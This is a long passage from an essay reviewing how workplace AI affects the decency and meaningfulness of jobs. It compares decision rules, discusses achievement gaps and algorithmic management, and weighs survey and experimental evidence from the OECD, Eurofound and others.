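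Other people may also treat a worker's love of her job as a reason to offer her less. *Understanding contemporary forms of exploitation* (Kim, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) found, across seven studies and a meta-analysis, that people consider poor treatment, such as unpaid extra work and demeaning tasks unrelated to the job, more acceptable if the worker is passionate about the job. These judgements do not show how often managers act this way. But a manager who shares them might find it easier to ask a devoted claims handler to stay late than to ask a less devoted colleague.

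The zookeepers show that some people can find indecent work meaningful, but most people may still need decent work first. Their case also doesn't show that decency matters less, because employers can owe people safe conditions and adequate pay whether or not these make work meaningful. Someone who loves her job too much to leave may need guaranteed minimum standards more than most workers do, because she cannot credibly threaten to quit.

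### Three ways to reach a verdict

In this hypothetical example, two workers rate their jobs from 1 to 7 for decency and for meaning, before and after their employers introduce an AI system. A decency score of 4 or more counts as acceptable.

| | Decency | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 5 → 6 | 6 → 4 |
| Worker B | 3 → 5 | 6 → 4 |

Under a *floor-first* rule, a change that lifts a job above the decency floor is an improvement, and one that drops it below makes the worker worse off, regardless of how the change affects meaning. Whether any other change is an improvement depends on its effect on meaning if the job stays above the floor, and on its effect on decency if the job stays below.

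Under a *weighted sum*, each criterion gets a weight and the worker is better off if the total rises. With equal weights, we can add the two scores.

The third rule weighs each feature by *the pay that workers would give up* for it. Suppose both workers would give up 3% of their pay for one more point of decency and 5% for one more point of meaning. Both have then lost meaning worth 10% of their pay, while worker A has gained decency worth 3% and worker B has gained decency worth 6%.

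| | Floor first | Equal-weight sum | Pay equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Worse off | Worse off (11 → 10) | Worse off (−7%) |
| Worker B | Better off | Unchanged (9 → 9) | Worse off (−4%) |

The rules agree about worker A but give three different verdicts on worker B, without any disagreement about what happened to her.

#### Floor first

This rule follows most closely from the idea that decent work is owed to everyone. Worker B had a job that nobody should have had to do, and now she has an acceptable one. But the verdict depends heavily on where the floor is. If it were 6 instead of 4, worker A's job would rise from unacceptable to acceptable, and she would count as better off. If it were 3, worker B's job would have been acceptable all along, and she would count as worse off.

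The rule also gives too much weight to tiny improvements that cross the floor. A rise in decency from 3.9 to 4 would outweigh a fall in meaning from 7 to 1. Once a job is above the floor, further gains in decency don't count, so worker A's improvement doesn't affect the verdict.

As on the Decent Work Scale, a job can have a good total score and still fail on one condition, so the rule needs a separate floor for each condition. *Latent profile analysis on the decent work of Chinese employees* sorted 780 employees into three groups: one with low pay, one with little free time, and one with decent work overall. If an AI system raises pay above its floor but pushes free time below its floor, a rule with separate floors doesn't clearly settle whether the job has improved.

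#### A weighted sum

Adding the two scores reflects the size of every change and avoids a judgment that suddenly flips when a score crosses a minimum. But it lets meaning compensate for conditions that nobody should have to accept. A job that scores 1 for decency and 7 for meaning gets the same total as one that scores 4 on both. A zoo could therefore offset the effect of a dangerous enclosure on a job's total score by reminding its keepers how much the animals need them.

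Weighting decency and meaning equally is also a judgment, because it treats one point of decency as worth as much as one point of meaning. The questionnaires provide no reason to do so, since their points measure different things. If decency counts twice as much as meaning, worker A's total stays at 16 and worker B's rises from 12 to 14, so worker A is no worse off than before and worker B is better off.

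#### The pay workers would give up

One way to choose the weights is to measure how much pay workers would give up for each feature of a job, since this reflects their own priorities. The economist Nicole Maestas and colleagues asked American workers to choose between pairs of hypothetical jobs with different pay and conditions. If workers split evenly between a job with flexible hours and an otherwise identical one that pays 10% more, flexible hours are worth roughly 10% of pay to a typical worker. Workers valued paid leave and relief from heavy physical work more than frequent chances to benefit the community, which was the feature in the study closest to meaningful work.

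Studies that ask about meaning directly tend to find that people value it highly. Martela and colleagues cite three in which people would accept significantly lower salaries for more meaningful work. In one of them, by Hu and Hirsh (2017), the lowest salary people would accept was about a third lower for a job they considered personally meaningful than for one they considered meaningless. The study Mortimer cites for the figure of 23% of future lifetime earnings asked about work that was always meaningful. Maestas and colleagues' experiment asked about a chance to benefit the community, which is only one possible source of meaning, and included it as one feature among several. How much pay people would give up for meaning therefore depends partly on how researchers describe it.

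People's answers also depend on how much pay they can afford to give up. Suppose worker B is so badly paid that she would give up only 2% of her pay for a point of meaning, but still 3% for a point of decency. Her loss of meaning then counts as 4% of her pay instead of 10%, and the rule counts her as 2% better off overall. Her work has lost the same amount of meaning, but the loss counts for less because she is poor.

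Using pay to measure decency is also somewhat circular, since adequate pay is part of decent work. If zookeepers accept low wages because they love animals, their choices show how much they value the work, but not that the wages are fair. Under the ILO's standard, some conditions, such as the right to join a union, should not have a price.

It may be best to combine the rules by setting a fixed minimum for each condition that every worker is owed and letting the worker's own priorities decide above that minimum. Worker B would then be better off if her low decency score reflected a breach that her employer has now corrected. Worker A's job was acceptable before and after, so whether she is better off would depend on whether she prefers the better conditions or the more meaningful work.

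## How AI can change the ingredients of decency and meaning

An employer has to know which features of a job an AI system will change before weighing a gain in decency against a loss of meaning. Philosophers and organisation researchers have described several ways these changes could make a job better or worse, but their arguments can't be used to estimate how often either happens.

### Replacing, tending and amplifying

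Bankins and Formosa judge a job on five dimensions, which they draw from Hackman and Oldham's job features and the four sources of meaning behind the Comprehensive Meaningful Work Scale. *Task integrity*, which is close to task identity, concerns whether the worker completes a whole piece of work. *Skill cultivation and use*, *task significance* and *autonomy* largely keep their earlier meanings, except that autonomy now includes freedom from intrusive monitoring. *Belongingness* is a sense of unity with other people at work. Feedback is not one of the five, so the news about appeals that raised the claims handlers' motivating potential score would not count here.

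An employer can use AI to *replace* some of a worker's tasks, to create new work *tending the machine*, or to *amplify* what she already does.

Recruitment software that shortlists applicants for interview replaces a large and skilled task in hiring. A recruiter who hands this task over and gets only routine work in return completes less of the process, exercises less judgement, and has less influence on who gets the job and less control over her own work. If a chatbot also answers the questions that colleagues used to bring to her, she meets fewer people. She may lose little or nothing if she gets equally demanding work instead. Bankins and Formosa give the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for working out the structure of proteins. Scientists who no longer have to do this by experiment can concentrate on other steps towards curing diseases, although some of them no longer use a skill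 they spent years acquiring.

Tending the machine covers two kinds of work. People who *manage* the machine train others to use it, explain its output and handle the exceptions. This work is varied, but it can separate them from the people they serve. Metro drivers who moved into such roles after driverless trains replaced them had wider responsibilities but found the work less significant, because passengers' safety no longer depended directly on them. People who *mind* the machine label its data or check its output, for example by confirming that it has recognised an image correctly. Employers often outsource this work in small pieces to low-paid people who never see what it is for.

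Corti, a system that analyses emergency calls, amplifies the work of the operator who answers them. It draws on thousands of earlier calls to assess how serious the caller's condition is and recommend what to do. The operator still does the whole job, but also learns to interpret the advice and may save more lives.

Bankins and Formosa's expectations are roughly these:

| Use of AI | Task integrity | Skills | Significance | Autonomy | Belongingness |
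|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing simple tasks | Same or better | Same or better | Little change | Better if the time goes to work she values | Worse if the tasks involved other people |
| Replacing complex tasks with nothing comparable | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse if the tasks involved other people |
| Managing the machine | Better | Better | Mixed | Mixed | Better |
| Minding the machine | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse |
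| Amplifying | Same or better | Same or better | Better | Better, unless the system also monitors her | Mixed |

Amplifying has mixed effects on belongingness because the same software can help some workers and put others under surveillance. In a call centre, software that scores every call gives quality assurance staff better information for training operators. The operators may find it intrusive, and the two groups may feel they have less in common.

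The bottom half of the table is less informative than it looks, because Bankins and Formosa define minding the machine as mundane, fragmented work and then expect it to be less meaningful. It is harder to tell which checking jobs fit that definition. A claims handler who checks AI drafts validates output, which is typical of minding, but she also decides whether a family gets its money. Bankins and Formosa treat managing and minding as two ends of a range, and her place on it depends on how much she can still investigate and change.

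They also wrote about narrow systems, which they expected to take over mainly specific tasks. A general-purpose language model, by contrast, can summarise the file, write the letter and propose the decision. An insurer that bought one to amplify the handlers' work could later use it to replace that work without buying anything else.

Employers can sometimes restore workers' sense that their work matters by sharing stories from the people who benefit from it. This could help a handler see the good she does. But if her checks make no difference, the stories change only how she feels about the job.

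### Recognition as well as skill

Smids, Nyholm and Berkers (2020) also find, in *Robots in the Workplace*, that robots can significantly help or harm meaningful work. They examine five aspects of it: purpose, social relationships, skills and self-development, self-esteem and recognition, and autonomy. A robot that takes over a radiologist's routine tasks may give her more time for patients and may require her to learn new skills, but she may also have fewer human colleagues.

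Their list includes recognition, which Bankins and Formosa do not treat as a separate dimension. If robots make surgery easier, the best surgeons may lose some prestige because others can match them. In their summary of the article, Ghosh and colleagues add that working with advanced technology can improve an occupation's image. Both could happen to claims handlers. Outsiders might be impressed that they work with AI, but their colleagues might no longer notice who writes the best letters.

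### The achievement gap

A worker can lose recognition for something she still does well. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm are concerned with a different loss, in which there is less for her to take credit for. They argue that automation creates *achievement gaps*, where people can no longer achieve things in their work that they used to. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, discusses their argument, which we can set out in five steps:

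1. Achievement is an important part of what makes work meaningful.
2. The size of an achievement depends on how valuable the result is, how far the person caused it, how much effort or other cost she committed to it, and whether she acted voluntarily.
3. Automation tends to leave people producing less valuable things, weakens their causal connection to the valuable ones, and reduces the effort they commit or diverts it to something pointless.
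4. Automated work therefore offers fewer or smaller achievements.
5. Unless something else makes up for the loss, the work becomes less meaningful.

The handler might once have spent an hour explaining to a family why their policy covered the kitchen but not the roof. Now she reads a draft for four minutes, changes a word and signs it. The family still gets a good letter, but she put in little effort and did little to make it good. Her own contribution was a review, which may be worth less than the letter. The only condition that hasn't changed is that her work is voluntary, and Danaher and Nyholm do not rely on that condition.

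They think the handler's work loses meaning because they accept a hybrid account like Wolf's and hold that achievement connects a worker to the worthwhile thing she cares about. The handler may still care about the family, and the letter may still help them, but she can no longer say that she explained things to them herself.

The size of the gap depends on how people and machines divide the work. Danaher and Nyholm distinguish people who supervise machines, people who maintain them and people who follow their orders. The handler supervises if she decides what a fair letter should say and has the system write it. She is closer to following orders if the software drafts the letter and she is expected to sign it.

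### Which step the critics reject

One objection to step 3 is that choosing, directing and checking are achievements too. A handler who spots a misread exclusion clause in a draft, and so gets a family the money they are owed, has used her skill to produce something valuable. This objection is convincing if the drafts contain mistakes that take expertise to find and she has time to look for them. It gets weaker as the system improves, because few results depend on her checking when nearly every draft is right.

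A second reply is that teams already share credit. A surgeon and an anaesthetist can both be proud of an operation that neither could have performed alone. This challenges how steps 2 and 3 treat causal contribution, because a person can make a real contribution without producing the whole result. But the anaesthetist has a claim to the result because the operation could not have gone ahead without her. If the insurer would have sent the same letter without the handler's check, the handler's claim is much weaker. Sharing credit therefore helps workers whose part is necessary but does little for those whose part has become a formality.

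One objection to step 5, which Danaher and Nyholm allow for, is that companionship, learning or autonomy could compensate for lost achievement. An insurer could, for instance, give its claims handlers more say over which claims they take, but not if it used the same software to assign the claims and time the checks.

Scripter's main objection is to the scope of the conclusion in step 4. Automation could create some achievement gaps without reducing achievement overall. Showing an overall reduction requires evidence that automation removes more opportunities for achievement than it creates, and Scripter describes two ways it can create them.

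*Achievement spread* occurs when automating one task lets less skilled people achieve more in the work as a whole. A diagnostic system may take away a cancer specialist's pride in spotting a rare tumour, but it could also let doctors in remote areas save patients they would otherwise have lost. Diagnosis matters mainly because it helps cure people, and one doctor's success in curing patients does not diminish another's.

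In an *achievement swap*, automating a task frees time for another task that offers at least as much opportunity for achievement. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had replaced difficult, tedious calculations and left more time for modelling, which was also difficult but more enjoyable. Scripter also gives the more everyday example of cash machines, which left bank tellers more time to advise customers.

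Both effects require the rest of the job to remain challenging. Scripter imagines a device that lets anyone cure any illness with a touch. It would do enormous good, but using it would not be much of an achievement. Using today's medical tools is more of an achievement, because a doctor still has to choose treatments, operate and talk to frightened people. Scripter leaves open whether gains will outweigh losses across the economy. As AI systems take on more of the tasks in a job, past cases of workers swapping one task for another become a less reliable guide, because fewer demanding tasks may remain.

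Scripter also thinks Danaher and Nyholm misdescribe one of their examples, the warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm. Choosing a path between shelves was never much of an achievement, and moving hundreds of items in a shift is as physically hard as before. But the worker has lost control over her movements, and the scanner that directs her also reports her pace to managers. Scripter calls this an *autonomy gap*. A manager who thinks the problem is a lack of achievement may introduce prizes for the fastest picker, which would leave the surveillance in place and could make the work more exhausting.

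Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, describes Knell and Rüther's "striving gaps", in which people lose both a valuable result and the effort of pursuing it. In *The Meaningfulness Gap in AI Ethics* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Markus Rüther applies the idea to any task that gives life meaning. He judges how serious a gap is by whether AI takes over all or part of the task, whether people keep a veto, how many people the gap affects and how long it lasts. The loss then has to be weighed against gains such as safety or health. The handler has a veto because she can refuse to sign, but her gap is partial only if she can refuse without getting into trouble.

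### Work that a machine could have done

In *Replaceable but Employed* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans models how work can lose meaning even if the employer has not automated anything. In his model, workers value both producing something useful and knowing that it depends on them. If a machine could credibly do the work, the second source of meaning weakens, even though the worker keeps her job.

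A handler who still writes every letter herself might feel this after watching a rival insurer's system write letters that seem just as good. This differs from an achievement gap, because she still causes the letter and puts in as much effort as before. Similarly, a doctor who saves a patient has still saved her even if another doctor was on call. But the handler loses the belief that the family needed her in particular. If the machine's letters are worse than hers, that belief was true and she was wrong to give it up.

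In Gans's model, if wages adjust fully, employers have to pay more to make up for the lost meaning. If wages adjust only partly, workers bear some of the loss. A developer can also profit by demonstrating a machine publicly before licensing it, because the demonstration makes human work less valuable and so makes the machine more attractive by comparison. Unlike better technology, publicity doesn't improve what the machine produces. These are theoretical results, and they depend on how much people care about being needed. The model is most relevant to ownership of AI-assisted work when a worker is unsure whether her own contribution changed the result.

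### From saved time to working conditions

Decency depends heavily on what the employer does with the time a tool saves. If an insurance claims handler writes twelve decision letters a day and each takes half an hour, she spends six hours on them. With AI drafts, each takes ten minutes, so the same twelve letters take two hours. The insurer could let her go home earlier, give her time to phone claimants, or raise her target to 36 letters. With the higher target, she would work the same six hours but answer for three times as many decisions.

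Work can intensify even if nobody raises the target. Fortune (2026) reports a Harvard Business Review study in which workers who adopted AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and extended their work into more hours of the day, often without being asked. Speed is also the easiest effect of AI for a manager to see, so it can become the measure of good performance. A handler who works faster may then be expected to keep up that pace.

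Monitoring, which is on the ILO's list of effects, can change working conditions by changing how people behave. Bankins and Formosa give the example of software that judges whether people are paying attention in online meetings. Workers may act attentive for the camera or look for ways to fool the software, and either takes effort away from the meeting. *Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026) reports an experiment with hypothetical workplaces in which people rated work as less meaningful when AI monitored safety, alone or together with humans, than when only humans did.

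A tool can also affect pay and security by changing what the job involves. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the nature and quality of jobs*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Nurski and Hoffmann (2022) begin with how technology changes the division of labour in an organisation. Employers often tie pay grades to job titles and descriptions. An insurer that renames claims handlers "draft reviewers" could keep current staff on their old salaries and pay new hires less. If the work also takes less skill, the insurer can replace its reviewers more easily.

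AI can also deprive entry-level workers of training. An experienced handler can spot a bad draft because she has written hundreds of letters herself. Recruits who only check drafts may never learn what she knows, and if the insurer stops hiring recruits, no one new gets the chance. The insurer may not notice the loss of training for years, because its experienced staff can still catch the errors.

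### Prescriptive and supportive uses

The same device can give a worker more autonomy or take it away. Nurski and Hoffmann give the example of a technician's headset. In a supportive use, the headset displays information that helps her decide what to do, so she gains autonomy and can use more of her skill. In a prescriptive use, it displays each step she must follow and lets a manager watch her follow them, so she loses both.

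They identify four uses of algorithmic management that affect the quality of jobs: instructing people how to work, scheduling shifts and tasks, monitoring and disciplining people, and coordinating tasks between them. In the studies they reviewed, more prescriptive uses tended to have worse effects on workers. Monitoring can make the other uses more prescriptive by removing the discretion that instructions had left. For example, workers can easily ignore a suggested order for the day's claims, but this becomes harder if the software reports everyone who departs from it.

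Nurski and Hoffmann also separate control over how people work from control over when they work, because losing one affects people differently from losing the other. The claims handler could be free to rewrite any draft but have no say over when the next one arrives. An employer who asked only whether she had "autonomy" could miss her lack of control over timing.

Nurski and Hoffmann call a job *deep* if the worker controls matters such as planning, methods and quality, and *shallow* if she only carries out instructions. Shallow jobs leave people unable to solve problems as they arise, but very deep ones can overload them with decisions, so more discretion is not always better. Good advice from an AI system could therefore relieve a handler who has too many difficult choices, as long as she is free to reject it.

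Whether the drafting system is supportive depends on how much extra work it takes a handler to disagree with it. An insurer can tell handlers that they are free to change any draft, yet require a written justification for every change and none for signing the draft as it is. If the target allows ten minutes per letter and a justification takes fifteen, a handler who changes a draft misses the target for that letter, which makes the draft close to an instruction.

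### Checking as a job

Checking can tire people by demanding attention while giving them little to do. Nurski and Hoffmann cite research that links the shift from active work to passive monitoring with mental exhaustion. The worker has to watch closely for problems that rarely occur, and she no longer has the tasks that used to keep her interested.

The handler also gets worse at checking. People who used to operate a system and now only supervise it gradually lose their skills and their understanding of how the work is done, so they become less able to detect errors or take over if the system fails. Researchers have documented this problem among aircraft pilots. The insurer keeps the handler in the process because she can recognise a wrong decision, but the new job gives her less of the practice that made her good at it.

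This evidence comes from a review that predates ChatGPT, and reading a draft letter is more active than watching an autopilot. A handler who investigates the file before reading the draft keeps practising her judgement, while one who checks only the draft for something odd is closer to passive monitoring. The difference affects decency as well as meaning. If nobody can understand how the system reached its decision, the handler may be accountable for errors she had no realistic way of finding. Bankins and Formosa warn that such opacity can make workers feel incompetent and leave it unclear who is responsible.

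### Losing the easy tasks

Automating routine tasks can give workers more time for interesting ones, but it also removes the rest that routine tasks provide. Employers often present only the gain. Nurski and Hoffmann point out that complex work makes better use of people's skills and tends to go with higher job satisfaction, while permanently high mental demands increase stress because workers lose the relief of simple tasks.

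Imagine that a claims handler deals with fourteen routine claims a day, at ten minutes each, and six difficult ones, at forty minutes each. She works for six hours and twenty minutes, four hours of it on difficult claims. An AI system then takes over the routine claims, and the insurer fills the time with more difficult ones. She now handles nine or ten difficult claims a day and does nothing else. Her hours and the time she has for each difficult claim are unchanged, and her total number of claims has fallen by about half, so a manager looking at those figures might conclude that her job had become easier.

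Ghosh and colleagues describe a study by Waardenburg of an organisation that automated straightforward customer service tasks. Employees then spent more of the day giving emotional support to customers in distress, and they found their work more meaningful. But they had also lost their simpler "take-a-breather" tasks, and the "psychological heaviness" of the remaining work made them less satisfied.

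The claims handler's employer could leave her some routine claims or schedule breaks between the difficult ones. Either would use some of the time the system saves. A manager who counts only closed claims would see this as waste, although the handler may need the pause to decide the next family's claim fairly.

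## What surveys and experiments have found

An AI drafting system could shorten a claims handler's day or fill it with difficult cases, and only evidence from real workplaces can show which happens more often. Researchers have mostly asked workers about enjoyment, satisfaction and health. They have seldom asked whether the work is meaningful, and have hardly ever checked jobs against the full list of conditions for decent work. Many workers who use AI say it has improved their jobs, but their advantage over non-users shrinks or disappears when researchers compare similar workers.

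### The OECD's surveys of AI users

In January and February 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, the OECD surveyed 5,334 workers in finance and manufacturing in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Companies in these industries were using AI mainly to detect fraud, analyse data, run production processes and maintain machines. The workers belonged to online panels that pay people to take surveys. Green, Salvi del Pero and Verhagen, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market*, report what the AI users among them said:

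| Effect of AI, according to its users | Finance | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Faster pace of work | 75% | 77% |
| More control over the order of tasks | 58% | 59% |
| Less control over the order of tasks | 20% | 21% |
| Better mental health | 54% | 55% |

Across the two sectors, 63% of users said AI had made their jobs more enjoyable. Nakavachara (2025), in *AI and Worker Well-Being*, quotes the question: "How do you think AI has changed how much you enjoy your job?" Workers could answer that AI had improved or worsened their enjoyment, by a little or a lot. They could also answer that it had had no effect or that they didn't know. They therefore had to remember what the job used to be like and judge how much of the change was due to AI. People who had lost their jobs or left after their employer adopted AI could not take part.

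A faster pace usually makes a job worse, but Green and colleagues note that it may not cause more stress, because it often came with more control over tasks. This does not apply to the fifth of users who had less control, some of whom were presumably also working faster. Enjoyment rose most often among people who develop or maintain AI systems and people who manage AI users. It rose less often among people who only used AI or whose work an algorithm managed, although most of them still reported an improvement.

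Nakavachara compared users with non-users in companies that had adopted AI. With age group, education, country and other characteristics held constant, users were 21 percentage points more likely to report that AI had increased enjoyment, 13 points more likely to report better mental health and 9 points more likely to report better physical health. But the two groups answered different questions, with users describing their own enjoyment and non-users describing how AI had changed the enjoyment of workers in their company.

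Nakavachara also grouped "no effect" and "don't know" with "worsened" as answers that reported no improvement. A claims handler who doesn't use AI may not know whether her colleagues enjoy their work more. If she answers "don't know", that widens the gap between users and non-users. Part of the 21-point gap may therefore arise because people know their own feelings better than other people's.

Satisfied workers were also about 18 points more likely than others to say that AI had improved enjoyment. AI may have made them satisfied, or people who like their jobs may view whatever their employer introduces more favorably. Controlling for job satisfaction reduced the gap between users and non-users only from 21 points to 20, but this adjustment cannot correct for the difference in the questions.

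### Robots and meaningfulness in European industries

Researchers can avoid relying on workers' memories by asking them only about their present jobs and getting data on technology elsewhere. Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev did this for industrial robots in *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (2023; published in *Research Policy* in 2024). They took workers' answers from the European Working Conditions Surveys of 2010, 2015 and 2021, covering 14 industries in 20 countries. Their index of meaningfulness combines answers about doing useful work and feeling that work is well done. Their index of autonomy covers workers' control over the order, methods and speed of their tasks.

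The researchers matched each worker to the change in the number of robots per 10,000 workers in that worker's industry and country over the preceding years. A simple comparison could mislead. Suppose German carmakers are losing money, so they buy robots and put more pressure on their staff. The pressure might make work feel less meaningful, but the robots would appear to be the cause.

Nikolova and colleagues therefore used instrumental variables. They predicted robot adoption in each industry from adoption in the same industry in the other countries, and used only the predicted part to explain workers' answers. Robot purchases by French and Spanish carmakers should depend on what robots can do and their prices, rather than on problems specific to German firms. The method fails if something affects an industry everywhere at once, such as a worldwide slump in car sales. It also cannot correct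 for differences in who chooses to work in industries that automate.

Doubling robotisation lowered meaningfulness by an estimated 0.9% and autonomy by 1%. Both indices have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so an average worker's meaningfulness score would fall by less than half a point, or about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

Nikolova and colleagues argue that such effects add up. In 2020 the food industry had 74 robots per 10,000 workers and the car industry had 629. They multiply 0.9% by this 7.5-fold increase to calculate that work in the food industry would become 6.8% less meaningful if it had as many robots per worker as the car industry. This probably overstates the loss, because their scale for robotisation works much like a logarithm, so each doubling should have about the same effect. Going from 74 to 629 takes just over three doublings, and at 0.9% each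 the total loss would be about 3%.

The loss of meaning was similar whatever workers' tasks, skills, age or gender. The loss of autonomy came entirely from workers with repetitive tasks, and working with computers offset it. In the 2021 survey, the effect on autonomy was positive, perhaps because workers had adapted or because that survey included more people with degrees.

These averages can hide opposite changes in the same workplace. Nikolova and colleagues describe a hospital pharmacy that installed a robot to dispense drugs. The pharmacists had more time to advise patients, and the technicians gained status because only they had permission to repair the robot. The assistants, who used to pick out the medicines themselves, now just loaded them into the machine.

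The study shows that automation can slightly reduce how meaningful people find their work. It has no data on AI or on whether any particular respondent worked with a robot. Industrial robots mostly move and handle objects, so the result may not apply to a system that writes letters.

### Exposed occupations and people who use AI

Giuntella, König and Stella (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, used a German panel survey, which interviews the same people year after year. They scored occupations for exposure to AI and compared how the well-being of exposed and unexposed workers changed once AI became more widely available. Well-being and health in the two groups had followed similar trends before then, which makes it more plausible that AI caused later differences.

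The study found no sizeable harm to well-being or mental health. Exposed workers' health and satisfaction with their health may have improved slightly, possibly because their jobs became less physically demanding. But when the researchers measured exposure to AI by workers' own reports instead of scores for their occupations, they found small negative effects on satisfaction with life and work. A 2023 version of the study, which the labour economics institute IZA summarised, had also reported lower job and life satisfaction among exposed workers. The data end in 2020, so none of these results concern generative AI.

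The two measures can give different answers even if both are accurate. As HCAMag's *AI's impact on employee wellbeing, according to science* notes, the occupational measure assumes that everyone in an occupation is equally exposed. A study that uses it estimates the average change across the occupation:

average change = (share who use AI × change among users) + (share who don't × change among non-users)

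Suppose a quarter of claims handlers use a drafting system, and their job satisfaction falls by 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. If the others' satisfaction stays the same, the average falls by 0.075 points, which a survey could easily miss. If the others become 0.1 points more satisfied, perhaps because the users now take the dullest files, a study of the whole occupation would correctly find no average effect, even though the users are less satisfied.

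Asking people directly has other problems. A handler may not know that the software ranking her files uses AI. Someone who is already unhappy may be more likely to notice it and mention it. The surveys also differ in whom they count as affected:

| Measure | Used by | Who counts as affected |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in the industry | Nikolova and colleagues | Everyone in the industry, including people who never see a robot |
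| Exposure of the occupation | Giuntella and colleagues | Everyone in the occupation, including people whose employers have not bought AI |
| Worker's own report | OECD surveys; Giuntella and colleagues' alternative measure | People who know, or believe, that AI is part of their work |

The choice also matters because users are not a random selection of exposed workers. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, found that people in more exposed occupations are much more likely to use generative AI. The link is stronger for people who have degrees, do a lot of analysis and problem-solving at work, or have a say in workplace decisions. Such people tend to have better jobs to begin with, so AI may not be the reason if they report more autonomy than non-users.

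*AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) uses a 2023 Statistics Finland survey of 5,742 employees, which is representative of the country's employees and had a response rate of 71%. Statistics Finland asked them whether their workplace used AI-based technology, such as chatbots, machine translation or speech recognition. About 9% said it did and that they were personally involved with it, 19% said it did but that they were not involved, and 71% said it did not.

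The next table compares employees who were personally involved with AI with employees whose workplaces did not use it. The researchers measured job satisfaction on a five-point scale and engagement with three statements, such as "I am enthusiastic about my work".

| Difference in favour of AI users | Simple comparison | Comparing similar workers |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 0.13 | 0.05 (may be zero) |
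| Work engagement | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The second comparison adjusts for occupation, education, health, industry, remote work and several other characteristics. Most of the difference in satisfaction then disappears, which suggests that AI users were more satisfied mainly because of who they were and what jobs they had. The difference in engagement shrinks to 12% of a standard deviation. It is three times as large among people who said it was "totally true" that AI was an essential part of their work, but only 99 people said this. They may also have been enthusiastic before they took up AI, since enthusiastic people are likely to try new tools.

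The survey included so few AI users that it could have missed a small effect on satisfaction. Still, its results are a reason to doubt studies based on less representative samples. Bryson and colleagues describe several that use reviews on Glassdoor, where people rate their employers. Some found that satisfaction improved most at moderate levels of AI exposure or adoption, and less or not at all at high levels. But reviewers choose to post, and researchers usually infer their exposure from their occupation.

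### The European Working Conditions Survey of 2024

For the latest European Working Conditions Survey, interviewers spoke face to face with 36,644 workers in 35 countries, mostly in the first half of 2024. About 12% used generative AI in their jobs, with national figures ranging from under 3% to about a quarter. These results describe an early stage of adoption, because use has grown quickly since then. In the United States, it rose from 26% of workers in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026, according to surveys that Henseke cites.

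Eurofound's press release *New technologies reshaping work, not destroying jobs* says that people who use generative AI, especially professionals and managers, have fewer monotonous tasks and are more likely to assess the quality of their own work. Both features bear on the skill and autonomy that many philosophers consider part of meaningful work. But this is an association, and the Finnish results show how misleading such associations can be. People who use generative AI may have had more varied work before they started using it, as analysts did compared with data-entry clerks.

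Eurofound's *A new world of work* reports that 43% of workers in the EU said technology had created new tasks in their jobs to at least some extent, while 31% said it had removed tasks. The questions were about technology in general, so a new booking system would count as much as a language model.

Henseke tried to isolate the effect of generative AI on these answers. People who adopt AI may work in jobs that are already changing, so he compared people in similar occupations across countries with different levels of adoption. If AI were reshaping tasks, people in exposed occupations should report more new or lost tasks in countries where AI had spread further. He found no clearly detectable effect. This may mean that workers had so far fitted AI into their existing tasks, or that questions about technology in general were too broad to detect a recent change.

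Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* also found that more than 80% of workers, counting AI users and non-users together, considered their work useful. Because the survey asked the same people about AI use, researchers can compare how useful the two groups find their work. They would still have to allow for differences in the groups' jobs, as Bryson and colleagues did in Finland.

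### Where the saved time goes

*The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, an ILO research brief by Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026), reviews what has happened so far to the time AI saves. Its most detailed evidence comes from Suh and Oh's representative survey of 5,512 South Korean workers. About 52% used generative AI for their jobs, and these users said it saved them an average of 3.8% of their active working time.

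People who saved more time did not report producing much more. Instead, the share of time they spent on leisure at work rose by 1.3 percentage points, and they moved some of their effort to other tasks. In a 40-hour week, a 3.8% time saving is about an hour and a half and 1.3 percentage points is about half an hour, so leisure would account for roughly a third of the time saved.

Estimates from other countries are similar in size. American users reported saving 5.4% of their weekly hours, and Danish users about 3%. Henseke notes that the Danish workers, who were in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, mostly spent the saved time on other work rather than leisure. About 8% of chatbot users in Denmark said AI had given them entirely new tasks, and the share was 17% where employers actively encouraged its use.

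These figures suggest that AI has not yet shortened the working day. Danish administrative records show no detectable change in hours or earnings within two years of ChatGPT's release, and Korean workers who take longer breaks still spend that time at work.

It is harder to say whether work has become less intense. An extra half-hour of leisure may only replace the rest that routine tasks used to provide. Merola and colleagues do not find that the saved time has reduced work pressure. The survey's averages do not show how demanding the remaining tasks are, or how many people save no time.

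The extra leisure may not last. Merola and colleagues say that many companies, particularly smaller ones, lack good measures of the time AI saves, so they have difficulty redirecting that time. If they measured it better, they could raise targets. In the OECD surveys, about three-quarters of AI users already reported a faster pace of work, though the surveys covered only two industries and older AI systems.

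Workers' estimates of the time they save may also be wrong. In a 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of the time, yet believed the tools had made them faster. In an experiment that did not rely on such estimates, access to Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot reduced the time people at many companies spent on email but did not change the quantity or mix of their tasks.

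### Experiments on motivation and emotion

In an experiment, researchers can avoid the problem that AI users differ from other people by deciding at random who uses AI. But most experiments last no more than a few hours and measure how people feel about a task rather than a job.

Wu and colleagues (2025, *Scientific Reports*) ran four online experiments with about 3,500 participants. Participants did a typical office writing task, such as drafting an email, with or without generative AI, and then did a different task. The researchers compared those who switched from AI to working alone with those who had worked alone throughout.

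AI improved performance on the first task, but the improvement did not carry over to the second. People who switched from AI to unaided work felt more in control but less motivated and more bored. In an article for *Harvard Business Review*, the researchers reported that motivation fell by an average of 11% and boredom rose by 20%.

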